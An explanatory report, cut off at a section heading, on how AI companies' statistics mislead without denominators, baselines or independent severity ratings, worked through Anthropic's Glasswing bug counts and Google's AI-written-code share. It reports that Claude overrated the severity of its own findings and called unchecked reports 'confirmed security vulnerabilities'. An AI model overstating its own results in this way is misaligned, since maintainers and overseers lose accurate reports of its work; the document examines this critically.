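# How AI companies' capability and impact statistics can mislead through missing baselines

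## What a statistic needs before it can be compared

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish statistics about their own products, including how many software flaws a model has found, what share of the company's code it writes, how many hours it saves office workers and how many users show signs of distress. Journalists repeat these figures, and customers and lawmakers act on them. Many of the counts are accurate, but a reader can't tell from a count alone whether it is high or low, or whether the AI system had anything to do with it. Companies often leave out the facts a reader would need to judge either.

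Suppose a company announces that its AI tool "found 1,000 serious faults" in widely used software. The company then adds that the tool searched 10,000 programs, so it found an average of one serious fault for every ten programs. Had it searched only 200, the same total would have meant an average of five per program, which would be far more alarming.

We then learn that the count came from the tool itself, which wrote 1,000 fault reports and marked them all serious. The company's engineers have so far checked 200 of these, chosen at random, and confirmed 120 as real faults. If the other 800 resemble the sample, about 600 of the 1,000 are real. An outside panel then grades the 120 on a published scale and agrees that 30 are serious. That is 15 percent of the 200 checked, so the 1,000 reports probably contain about 150 serious faults (somewhere between 100 and 200, allowing for sampling error).

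The company had also boasted that the number of serious faults rose from 400 in the spring to 1,000 in the autumn. Between the two announcements, it widened its definition of "serious" to include faults that merely crash a program. Under the spring definition, the number would have fallen to 350.

A comparison with an older scanner supports the company's claim, which otherwise looks weak. The same panel graded the older scanner's output on the same 10,000 programs and confirmed only 50 serious faults among its findings. The new tool finds about three times as many, which is a real advance, and the company would have made a better case by reporting this comparison.

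### The five requirements

A denominator is the total from which a count comes, and the choice of total determines what the figure measures. In the invented case, dividing faults by programs searched shows how common faults are, while dividing confirmed faults by reports checked (120 out of 200) shows how often the tool is right. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose operators must report certain crashes to the US road-safety regulator. A company whose cars cover more miles has more chances to crash, so nobody can rank companies by crash counts alone.

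A baseline is the comparison figure that shows whether a number is high or low. A crash rate for driverless taxis, for example, means little until a reader knows how often human drivers crash on similar roads.

Provenance means who or what produced a count, from which data and by which steps. It matters for the American crash reports because, as Lin and colleagues note, several reports may describe one crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

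A stable category includes the same things each time someone publishes the figure. Category drift occurs when the contents change but the series continues under the same name. California, for example, has expanded what developers of self-driving cars must report, so anyone comparing figures from before and after the change has to allow for it.

The last thing a statistic needs is an independent severity rating, a grade of seriousness from someone other than the company or its own model. Similarly, in medicine, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers state who graded each harm and whether the graders knew which treatment the patient had received.

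How many of the five a figure needs depends on the claim it supports. To show only that a tool can find a serious fault, a company needs one confirmed example, and the denominator hardly matters. The same count is not enough to support a comparison, such as a claim that the tool is better than last year, better than people, or more dangerous than a rival. Lin and colleagues describe using a count this way as a mismatch between measurement and claim. For example, regulators gather crash reports to notice problems, and the reports can serve that purpose well without showing which company's cars are safer.

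### Rates, differences and ratios

Three small formulas cover most of the comparisons that companies make.

rate = events ÷ those who could have had the event

difference = rate in group A − rate in group B

ratio = rate in group A ÷ rate in group B

The wording of the first formula matters because the numerator has to be drawn from the denominator. In its training material on risk, the Northwest Center for Public Health Practice says that the people in the numerator must come from the population at risk. Dividing serious faults by the number of the company's employees would be valid arithmetic, but the result would not be useful because the employees are not what is at risk of a fault.

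A rate can fall while the count rises. Suppose an AI service receives 100 complaints of harm in a year when it has 1 million users, and 200 the next year, when it has 4 million. Complaints have doubled, but the rate has halved, from 1 in 10,000 users to 1 in 20,000. Even the rate may not reflect how often harm occurs, because a newspaper story or a more visible complaint button could have changed how readily people complain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count of incidents combines: how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how widely people use the system, and how often harm occurs per use. To keep them apart, it proposes a fixed form of question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subjects at risk, the opportunity that exposes them,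 the risk event and the timeframe. In the example, the question is "Among people who used the service, how many suffered the harm per year?", and the number of complaints can at best approximate the answer.

A company that has two rates can report their difference or their ratio, and the choice changes how large the effect seems. The standard warning comes from Britain in the mid-1990s, when the public learned that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots by 100 percent. According to Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances*, about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pill had a clot, against 2 in 7,000 on the newer one. The risk had doubled, but the increase was only 1 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?* gives an estimate of 13,000 more abortions in England and Wales the following year.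 Pregnancy and abortion both carry a higher risk of clots than the newer pill did.

A ratio can make a small change look large because it omits the rates it was calculated from. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* notes that a fall from 10 percent to 5 percent and a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent are both a "50 percent reduction". The first spares 5 people in every 100, and the second spares 1. The paper also notes that both health professionals and laypeople find treatment effects larger and more convincing when they are stated in relative terms.

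The ratio is still useful because it tends to hold steadier than the difference when a result is applied to a population with a different starting risk. This is one reason *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends giving both measures. *CONSORT 2025* includes a model example from a trial that compared early treatment of infants with delayed, selective treatment. At their original due date, 429 of 1,344 infants in the early group (31.9 percent) had died or still depended on oxygen, compared with 514 of 1,346 (38.2 percent) in the other group. The ratio is 0.84 and the difference is 6.3 percentage points. Readers can recompute the percentages, ratio and difference from the four counts. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8 to 20 percent of trial reports give both measures.

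### Three kinds of baseline

A rate needs a baseline, and a company can usually choose which one to use. If an AI assistant at a hypothetical helpdesk solves 60 of every 100 customer requests, the company could compare that with the rate in an earlier period, the rate for another tool or person, or the rate with no tool at all.

| Baseline | Solved per 100 requests | Assistant's difference | Ratio |
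|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period: the same desk a year ago | 50 | +10 points | 1.20 |
| Alternative: experienced staff this month | 70 | −10 points | 0.86 |
| No tool: customers who get no help this month | 58 | +2 points | 1.03 |

The company can truthfully announce a 20 percent improvement on last year. But a manager deciding whether to replace staff would see that the assistant does worse than they do, and someone asking what the assistant contributes would see that most customers solve their problem without it.

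Only the last row is meant to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system. Drug regulators have thought about this for decades. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration issued with its European and Japanese counterparts, explains that the purpose of a control group is to separate the effect of the treatment from everything else that might have changed the outcome, such as the natural course of the disease or the patient's expectations. The regulators prefer a concurrent control group, which is drawn from the same population and followed over the same period, ideally with people assigned at random.

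The regulators put little trust in comparisons with an earlier period. Past patients may differ from today's in ways that nobody recorded, so the regulators accept such historical controls only in unusual cases, mainly when the illness follows a predictable course without treatment. The helpdesk comparison has the same weakness, because the company may have rewritten its confusing website in the meantime, making this year's requests easier. The regulators consider it even worse to compare results with a general impression of how things usually go, which they call "particularly treacherous".

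Even the right kind of baseline can be unfair. According to the FDA guideline, a drug trial can favour one side by using too low a dose of the rival drug, enrolling patients who have already failed to respond to it, or measuring results at a time that suits one product. A comparison of two painkillers, for example, can favour the faster-acting or the longer-lasting drug, depending on whether it gives more weight to the first minutes or to later hours. An AI company could similarly skew a comparison by giving human experts ten minutes for a task on which its software ran all night, or by comparing its software with an older tool only on problems that tool had failed to solve.

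Readers often cannot check for this. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports behind 101 tests of AI models that work with images and text. It found a human baseline in 49 of them, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

### False numbers and misleading ones

The problems described so far can arise even when a company's numbers are correct. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official statistics in the UK, has spent several years working out how to describe accurate claims that mislead. OSR's *A new definition* defines a misleading claim as one that uses statistics to make an otherwise accurate descriptive statement that the wider evidence would not support. In its example, interest rates fell from March to April but remained higher than in January. "Interest rates reduced from March to April" is correct, "Interest rates are falling"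 could mislead because it rests on a single month, and "Interest rates are at an all time low" is false.

The same three grades apply to claims about the invented fault-finding tool. The claim that the tool marked 1,000 reports as serious is accurate. The claim that serious faults rose from 400 to 1,000 is misleading because the definition changed between the two counts, although each was correct under the definition used at the time. A claim that engineers had confirmed 1,000 serious faults would be false. The original announcement, that the tool "found 1,000 serious faults", falls between the grades because it is accurate only if "found" means flagged and "serious" means whatever the tool labelled serious.

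OSR handles such cases by asking what a reasonable person would take the words to mean. Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, said he had "cleared" the asylum backlog by the end of 2023. The government could support this by pointing to a set of older cases that had each received some kind of initial review. But most people would take "cleared" to mean that no applications were awaiting an initial decision, and 98,345 still were on 31 December 2023.

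A comparison can also mislead when the data are sound and their publisher has warned against making it. Ed Humpherson's *Whose line is it anyway?* describes a High Court ruling on the British channel GB News, which had directly compared official health figures for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The health agency had cautioned against this because the two groups differed in risk, behaviour and testing. The court upheld the broadcasting regulator's right to step in.

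American securities law draws a related distinction between half-truths and silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the anti-fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert, and another who never mentions the cake. By that distinction, a company that publishes no fault count has only stayed silent, while one that publishes the count but omits the share its reviewers rejected is closer to telling a half-truth, though a court might not agree in a given case.

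AI announcements seem to go wrong mostly in this second way. In his 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on testing AI models, judged that specific claims about test scores are "almost always correct" but headline claims often mislead. He added that exaggeration need not be deliberate, since model performance is hard to measure and companies update their models without much notice.

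Omissions have other innocent causes. Describing an unrepaired software flaw shows attackers where to look, so a company may have to withhold its findings until a fix is out. Privacy can prevent it from publishing conversations with people in distress. Some teams write the announcement in a hurry, and some cannot afford a proper human comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, allows for this by asking developers who have no human baseline to explain why. Some of these reasons excuse less than others. A company that must withhold the details of a flaw can usually still state how many findings its reviewers checked and how many they rejected.

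OSR considered making the speaker's intention part of its test but dropped the idea, because intention is hard to establish and arguments about it are more heated than clarifying. The figures that AI companies have published on software flaws, code, working hours, test scores and user distress can also be assessed without establishing intention, because a missing denominator prevents readers from comparing a figure whether someone hid the denominator or forgot it.

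## Software flaws found by Claude: counts and severity ratings

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic wanted the makers of widely used programs to fix the flaws before attackers had a similar model. It has also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In October the company merged Glasswing and a related scheme into three tiers of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

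The open-source figures come with denominators and outsiders' severity ratings, so readers can check much of the information. Journalists and critics have still misread them, and the figures don't show how much better Claude is than the alternatives.

### From candidate to patch

The glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as all the distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produces, before anyone has checked them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, while an ordinary bug only makes a program misbehave. Much of the argument about Anthropic's numbers is over which flaws count as vulnerabilities.

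Anthropic passes some candidate flaws to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real, grades its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends the model's reports on other candidates to maintainers without an outside check, for example when the maintainers ask to see everything.

If the maintainers agree there is a problem, they release a patch. They may also publish an advisory, and the flaw may then receive a public identifier. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in an international catalogue of known flaws. A GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory) is an advisory on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. One flaw can have both, and some patched flaws have neither because the maintainers didn't announce the fix.

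Anthropic shows the totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a public ledger. Until a finding's disclosure window closes, the ledger shows a hash in place of its details. The hash is a short code computed from the full text of the finding. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed, though this doesn't show that the finding is real. The hashed text includes any severity ratings that Claude and the outside firm had given before the hash was computed, so Anthropic cannot quietly revise those ratings afterwards.

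### The May projection

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in *Project Glasswing* on 22 May 2026. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 candidate flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two grades on a four-step scale. Reviewers, nearly always from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be both real and high or critical.

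From this the company projected that the candidates already in hand would yield "nearly 3,900" high or critical vulnerabilities:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) = 6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

The projection is a reasonable estimate, but it assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings resemble the 1,752 reviewed ones. If reviewers had chosen findings at random, that assumption would be safe, and sampling error would move the result by only about 120 in either direction. But Anthropic describes a policy of putting the most severe findings first, and it does not mention random selection. If reviewers started with the critical findings, or with those that were easiest to reproduce, a smaller share of the rest will hold up. Without the assumption, the reviews establish only that the true number is between 1,094 (if none of the rest hold up) and 5,544 (if all of them do).

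It also leaves out any serious flaws that Claude underrated. Claude had graded 16,817 candidates medium or low. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that, across all severities, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8 percent. Of those reviews, 1,752 were of findings Claude had rated more severe, which leaves only about 150 for the lower-rated ones. The 90.8 percent therefore comes almost entirely from findings that Claude considered serious, and it shouldn't be applied to all 23,019 candidates.

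The same article wrongly gives 281 as the number of projects that Anthropic scanned. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and had sent reports to 281. Using 281 as the denominator gives an average of 82 candidates per project, but the actual average was below 23.

Anthropic's partners had meanwhile found "more than ten thousand" high or critical vulnerabilities, but the company does not say how many of these a person had confirmed, who graded them or how much code the partners searched. The announcement first credits the findings to Anthropic and its partners together and later to the partners alone, so it is unclear whose they are. Cloudflare, a partner that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Anthropic said it could not yet give details of partners' findings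 without endangering users, but it could have published the number that each partner had confirmed.

### The November dashboard

On its disclosure dashboard of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376, or about 17 percent.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
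| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls the 94.2 percent the true positive rate, and its meaning depends on what counts as "valid". Anthropic includes real bugs that someone had already reported, as well as "won't fix" findings, where the bug is real but the maintainers are unlikely to act, perhaps because an attacker couldn't normally reach the faulty code. The company says it has to rely on the firms' verdicts at this stage because it learns what maintainers think only after they have read the report. It therefore describes true positives as just one proxy for impact, and the number of patches as a more reliable but slower one. News stories that repeat the 94.2 percent should include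 that caveat.

In the dashboard's headline sentence, Anthropic writes that it has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open source projects". But 3,225 of these, or 63 percent, went to maintainers without outside review, and Anthropic labels them on the dashboard as possibly containing false positives. "Reports" would be the accurate word for most of the total.

Some of the categories also changed between May and November. In the May text, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE or GHSA. By November the corresponding figure was 733, which exceeds the number of patches. Anthropic now counts identifiers instead of flaws, so a flaw with both a CVE and a GHSA counts twice, and the count includes unpatched flaws. The dashboard explains the new definition, but a reader who compares 88 with 733 would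 see an eightfold rise that is partly due to the change in counting. The candidate count also covers more models than before. Anthropic attributed the 23,019 candidates to Mythos Preview, whereas the 37,966 include the output of other Claude models.

Anthropic handled another change better. Three totals, including the number of reports sent to maintainers, were lower in November than in October. Anthropic says in the dashboard notes that it stopped counting many findings that turned out to be duplicates, along with some that it withdrew. The correction seems to have been large. Anthropic put the number of unverified reports it had sent straight to maintainers at nearly 5,000 in October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), and at 3,225 on the November dashboard.

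Anthropic was still using the November figures at the end of the month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeats the figures of 5,087 and 629, and adds that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That last figure has no severity rating or explanation of what counts as an issue, so it is much harder to interpret than the open-source figures.

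### Three raters of severity

The ledger can record three severity ratings for each flaw, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. Claude's rating is a grade of its own finding. In the May figures, the firms' reviewers upheld Claude's rating for 62.4 percent of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical, judged another 28 percent to be real but less severe, and rejected 9 percent.

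Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, similarly compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026). Of the ledger findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent high or critical.

The 11-point gap between the firms' 62.4 percent and the maintainers' 51.3 percent doesn't measure how much stricter the maintainers were, because the two percentages are shares of different groups. The 62.4 percent is a share of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical, while the 51.3 percent is a share of all the findings in Garrity's comparison, including the 8.5 percent that Claude had rated lower. The published numbers allow a rough conversion. If maintainers agreed with all of Claude's lower ratings, they upheld 51.3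 ÷ 91.5, or 56 percent, of its high or critical ratings. If they raised every lower rating to high or critical, they upheld (51.3 − 8.5) ÷ 91.5, or 47 percent. The figure to compare with the firms' 62.4 percent is therefore between 47 and 56 percent.

Even then, the two samples contain different findings. The firms' sample includes flaws that no maintainer had yet heard of. A maintainer's rating typically comes from a published advisory, so Garrity's sample leaves out most reports that maintainers had rejected, fixed without comment or not yet read. If maintainers tend to write advisories for the flaws they take seriously, his comparison makes Claude look better than it should. He was also working four months later, with a different set of projects. Maintainers are probably somewhat stricter than the firms, but measuring the difference would require a set of findings that all three had rated.

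The raters may not have used the same scale either. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that the ledger omitted the metrics behind each rating. The security industry commonly rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which derives a score from answers to set questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password. With those answers, a reader could see whether Claude had misjudged the facts about a flaw or had weighed the same facts differently. It would also help to know whether the firms saw Claude's rating before they gave their own, just as drug trials often report whether the people grading side effects knew which treatment each patient received.

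Anthropic has sometimes combined ratings from different sources in a single figure. In May it estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical bugs to maintainers. It used a firm's or maintainer's rating where there was one, and Claude's rating for bugs it had sent unreviewed. Claude rated 175 of the unreviewed bugs high or critical, so up to a third of the 530 may be based on Claude's rating alone. Anthropic disclosed this, but the total still mixes two measures, and Claude's ratings are known to overstate severity.

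### What curl's maintainers found

Maintainers' accounts give more detail than the totals. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code that someone with access to the model ran for him in May. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", though only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three, which concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

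Stenberg concluded that the excitement around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He also praised the report, which described about 20 further bugs clearly and with hardly any false alarms, and he called AI tools in general far better than older code analysers. SecurityWeek reported that experts disagreed about whether the result reflected the model's limits or the maturity of curl, which people have been testing for decades. Either way, five findings are too few to give a meaningful rate.

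A larger set arrived in November. Anthropic had by then launched a service that scans important open-source projects at their request. As Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains, projects that enrol receive the model's reports without human review. Curl signed up, and on 5 November it received an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one of them medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

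| Curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 percent, identified a real problem, which is close to the 94.2 percent on Anthropic's dashboard. Only 11 percent identified what curl would call a vulnerability. A company could accurately quote the 91 percent and its critic the 11 percent, and they would seem to be describing different tools. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

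The 11 percent figure cannot be applied to Anthropic's other findings. The outside firms had not reviewed these reports, and Claude had put all but one of them in the lowest grade, whereas the firms mostly review findings that Claude considers serious. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. Even before this batch, 43 percent of the vulnerability reports curl had received from all sources in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs.

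Other maintainers have had better results. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, scanned its software with a later model, Mythos 5, after giving it each project's threat model, a description of the attacks the project tries to withstand. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports low levels of false positives and some critical vulnerabilities. A threat model specifies which bugs count as vulnerabilities in a project, a distinction that most of the curl reports got wrong.

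### Errors in the criticism

The most widely quoted criticism of Project Glasswing is that it has led to only 217 fixes. Garrity got that number by counting the ledger entries with the status "fixed" for VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November. Anthropic's dashboard, updated a week earlier, lists 629 patched flaws. The two sources have disagreed from the start.

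| | Dashboard: patched | Ledger: fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May | 97 | 27 |
| September | 421 | 202 |
| November | 629 | 217 |

The choice of source matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck reports 15 additional fixes since September, while the dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period.

Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody had checked the ledger properly. Delay may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. But most of the 421 flaws that maintainers had patched by early September should have passed that point by November, and the ledger still showed only 217 fixes. Delay alone can't account for this, so VulnCheck's complaint that the two records don't match is fair. The lower number isn't necessarily the right one, though. VulnCheck's own search of public sources found 442 CVEs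 that it could attribute to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger's list of fixes is incomplete, although a CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists.

VulnCheck then compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates. Most of those candidates are unchecked guesses that no maintainer has seen, so nobody could have fixed them. The 629 patches are 12 percent of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received. Any tool that produces many rough candidates will look bad by VulnCheck's method. In Wolf and Cochran (2026), *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub describes a pilot with Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Dividing the eventual fixes by the number of raw findings would penalise the two companies for filtering.

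VulnCheck found that about 1,650 ledger entries were labeled as duplicates and took this as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. According to Anthropic's glossary, the label means that a finding turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and if they are as common among the unreviewed candidates, the 37,966 contain far fewer separate flaws than the number suggests. Other people do fix some flaws first. In September, Garrity had found 18 that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

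Press coverage of the review added more errors. Poireault writes that the 217 fixes are less than 0.5 percent of the total, but 217 ÷ 37,966 is 0.57 percent. He also writes that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 of the 5,276 relevant vulnerabilities, and gives this share as "almost 13%". It is 92 percent; 4,866 is 13 percent of the 37,966 candidates. He describes the 5,276 as validated, but they are the ledger entries that Anthropic had neither withdrawn nor marked as duplicates, and the company had sent many of them out unreviewed.

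VulnCheck sells data that helps companies prioritize vulnerabilities, so it benefits if readers conclude that AI-generated findings need sorting. Anthropic sells the models that produce the findings. Both have published enough for others to check their arithmetic. VulnCheck's comparison of severity ratings is well supported, but its headline number is not.

### Why there are few patches

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day period its policy normally allows before it discloses a flaw. Some maintainers patch flaws without an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the fix itself and may miss it. Maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

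The 90-day period explains fewer of the missing patches now than it did then. All 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were more than 160 days old by 2 November. Some of the 629 patches surely belong to later reports, but even if they all belonged to these early ones, about 60 percent of the early reports would still have no known patch. Some of these may have been duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it. For the rest, maintainers presumably lacked people or time, or decided that the bug was not worth the trouble. Nobody outside the projects can tell from the published totals how many reports fall into each group.

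There is evidence that maintainers are short of time. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) records that curl was receiving more than one security report a day in May, four to five times the rate of 2024. For each report, Stenberg had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find when the flaw was introduced and draft an advisory. His wife had begun to worry about his working hours. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a separate product, Claude Security. It attributed the faster pace largely to these customers not needing volunteers or a disclosure process.

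People to check the findings are also in short supply. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates grew by about 91 a day while the outside firms reviewed about 27 a day, so the number still waiting for outside review rose from 21,119 to 31,590. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives this bottleneck as a reason for offering unreviewed reports to projects that want them. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers, as curl's volunteers discovered. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027. If that brings details into the ledger sooner, counts from before and after the change will not be directly comparable.

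### What other tools would have found

None of these figures shows how many of the flaws an older model or a rival's tool would have found with the same effort. Anthropic does offer some comparisons. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. A better model is probably part of the reason, but a partner that joins a high-profile security project may also assign more engineers to it and spend more on computing. Anthropic doesn't report either.

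Anthropic had earlier announced that its team found over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code with Opus 4.6. Comparing that figure with the 23,019 candidates from Mythos Preview would be even cruder. Readers can't treat the 46-fold difference as an improvement without knowing how many projects the team had scanned with the older model, for how long, and whether the 500 had passed a check that most of the 23,019 had not.

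The order in which tools are used also affects how many bugs each one finds. Before the Mythos scan in May, curl's developers had used AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg points out that these tools had easier bugs to find because they came first. A simple count would therefore understate Mythos's relative ability on curl, and also in the Firefox comparison, where the earlier model had already removed some of the flaws.

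A better comparison came about almost by accident after Stenberg posted on 24 August that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, then ran its own system on the code and submitted 29 reports. Curl's maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Stanislav Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in publicising the result, but the baseline was public before AISLE began, and the maintainers decided which reports counted as vulnerabilities. However, nobody has published how much computing or human help went into each scan, the comparison covers only one project, and AISLE could choose whether to write about it.

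The dashboard also gives no information about the flaws a model misses, because a true positive rate covers only those it reports. Later fixes to curl provide at least some evidence of missed flaws. The release that followed the May scan fixed a record 18 CVEs, only one of them from the Mythos report (AISLE, 2026). In October the project was preparing fixes for 22 more, one of which Stenberg (2026) called "rather significant" in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. By mid-November Stenberg put the year's total at 81 from all reporters. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after the scans, and other researchers may have used Claude to find them. But an empty scan is weak evidence that no flaws remain, and Anthropic's scanner found five more vulnerabilities in curl in November.

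A fair test would give Mythos Preview, an older Claude model and a rival's tool the same version of the same projects, with equal budgets for computing and human help. Reviewers would then judge all the reports together without knowing which tool had produced them. The results would show which flaws only the newest model can find, and which flaws each tool missed but another found. Anthropic could compare Mythos Preview with its own older models on a random sample of the projects it has already scanned. This would take up scarce reviewer time, but a few hundred such reviews would reveal more about the model's advantage than another 10,000 candidate flaws.

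## The share of code written by AI

AI companies also publish the share of their own code that AI writes. To calculate it, someone has to decide what counts as code and which code belongs in the total, and those choices can more than double the result. Unlike when counting software flaws, nobody has to judge whether each item is real or how serious it is.

### Two percentages for the same month

The clearest example comes from Google's own engineers. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, describe an AI tool that suggests how to continue a piece of code while a developer types, much as a phone suggests the next word. They measured its use inside Google over four weeks in March 2025 with this formula:

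AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)

The result was 28.7 percent. When they left pasted text out of the denominator, it was 70.6 percent.

Of every 100 characters, 28.7 came from AI suggestions that developers accepted. Those 28.7 were 70.6 percent of the characters that weren't pasted, so AI and typed text together came to 28.7 ÷ 0.706, or about 41 characters. Developers therefore typed about 12 characters and pasted about 59.

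| Source of text | Per 100 characters | Share without pastes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI suggestions | 29 | 71% |
| Typing | 12 | 29% |
| Pasting | 59 | not counted |

There are arguments for both denominators. One reason to leave pastes out is that a developer who moves a function from one file to another hasn't written anything new. But a developer who copies an old function and adapts it has produced new code largely without AI, and leaving that out makes AI's share look bigger. Some pasted text may also have been written by a chatbot. The engineers left out very long pastes and pastes of whole files, and counting those would have brought the figure below 28.7 percent.

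Google had earlier published only the share that excludes pasted text. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that AI helped complete 50 percent of code characters, with a note under a chart that the denominator excluded copied and pasted text. Calculated the same way, the share for March 2025 was 70.6 percent, a rise of about 20 points in nine months. Someone who compared the 50 percent with the 28.7 percent, which includes pasted text in the denominator, would wrongly think AI's share had nearly halved.

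Neither version has a baseline. Code editors could complete single words long before they had AI, as Chandra and Tabachnyk point out, so an older tool would have filled in some of the characters now credited to AI. The formula also seems to count characters when the developer accepts them, whether or not they remain in the finished program.

These gaps matter less for improving the tool, which was the engineers' purpose. In one experiment, they randomly assigned developers to two groups of more than 2,500 each and gave one group a version that took more of the surrounding code into account. After two weeks, AI's share was 11 percent higher, in relative terms, in that group than in the other. The denominator was defined the same way for both groups, so the comparison was fair.

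### What Google told investors

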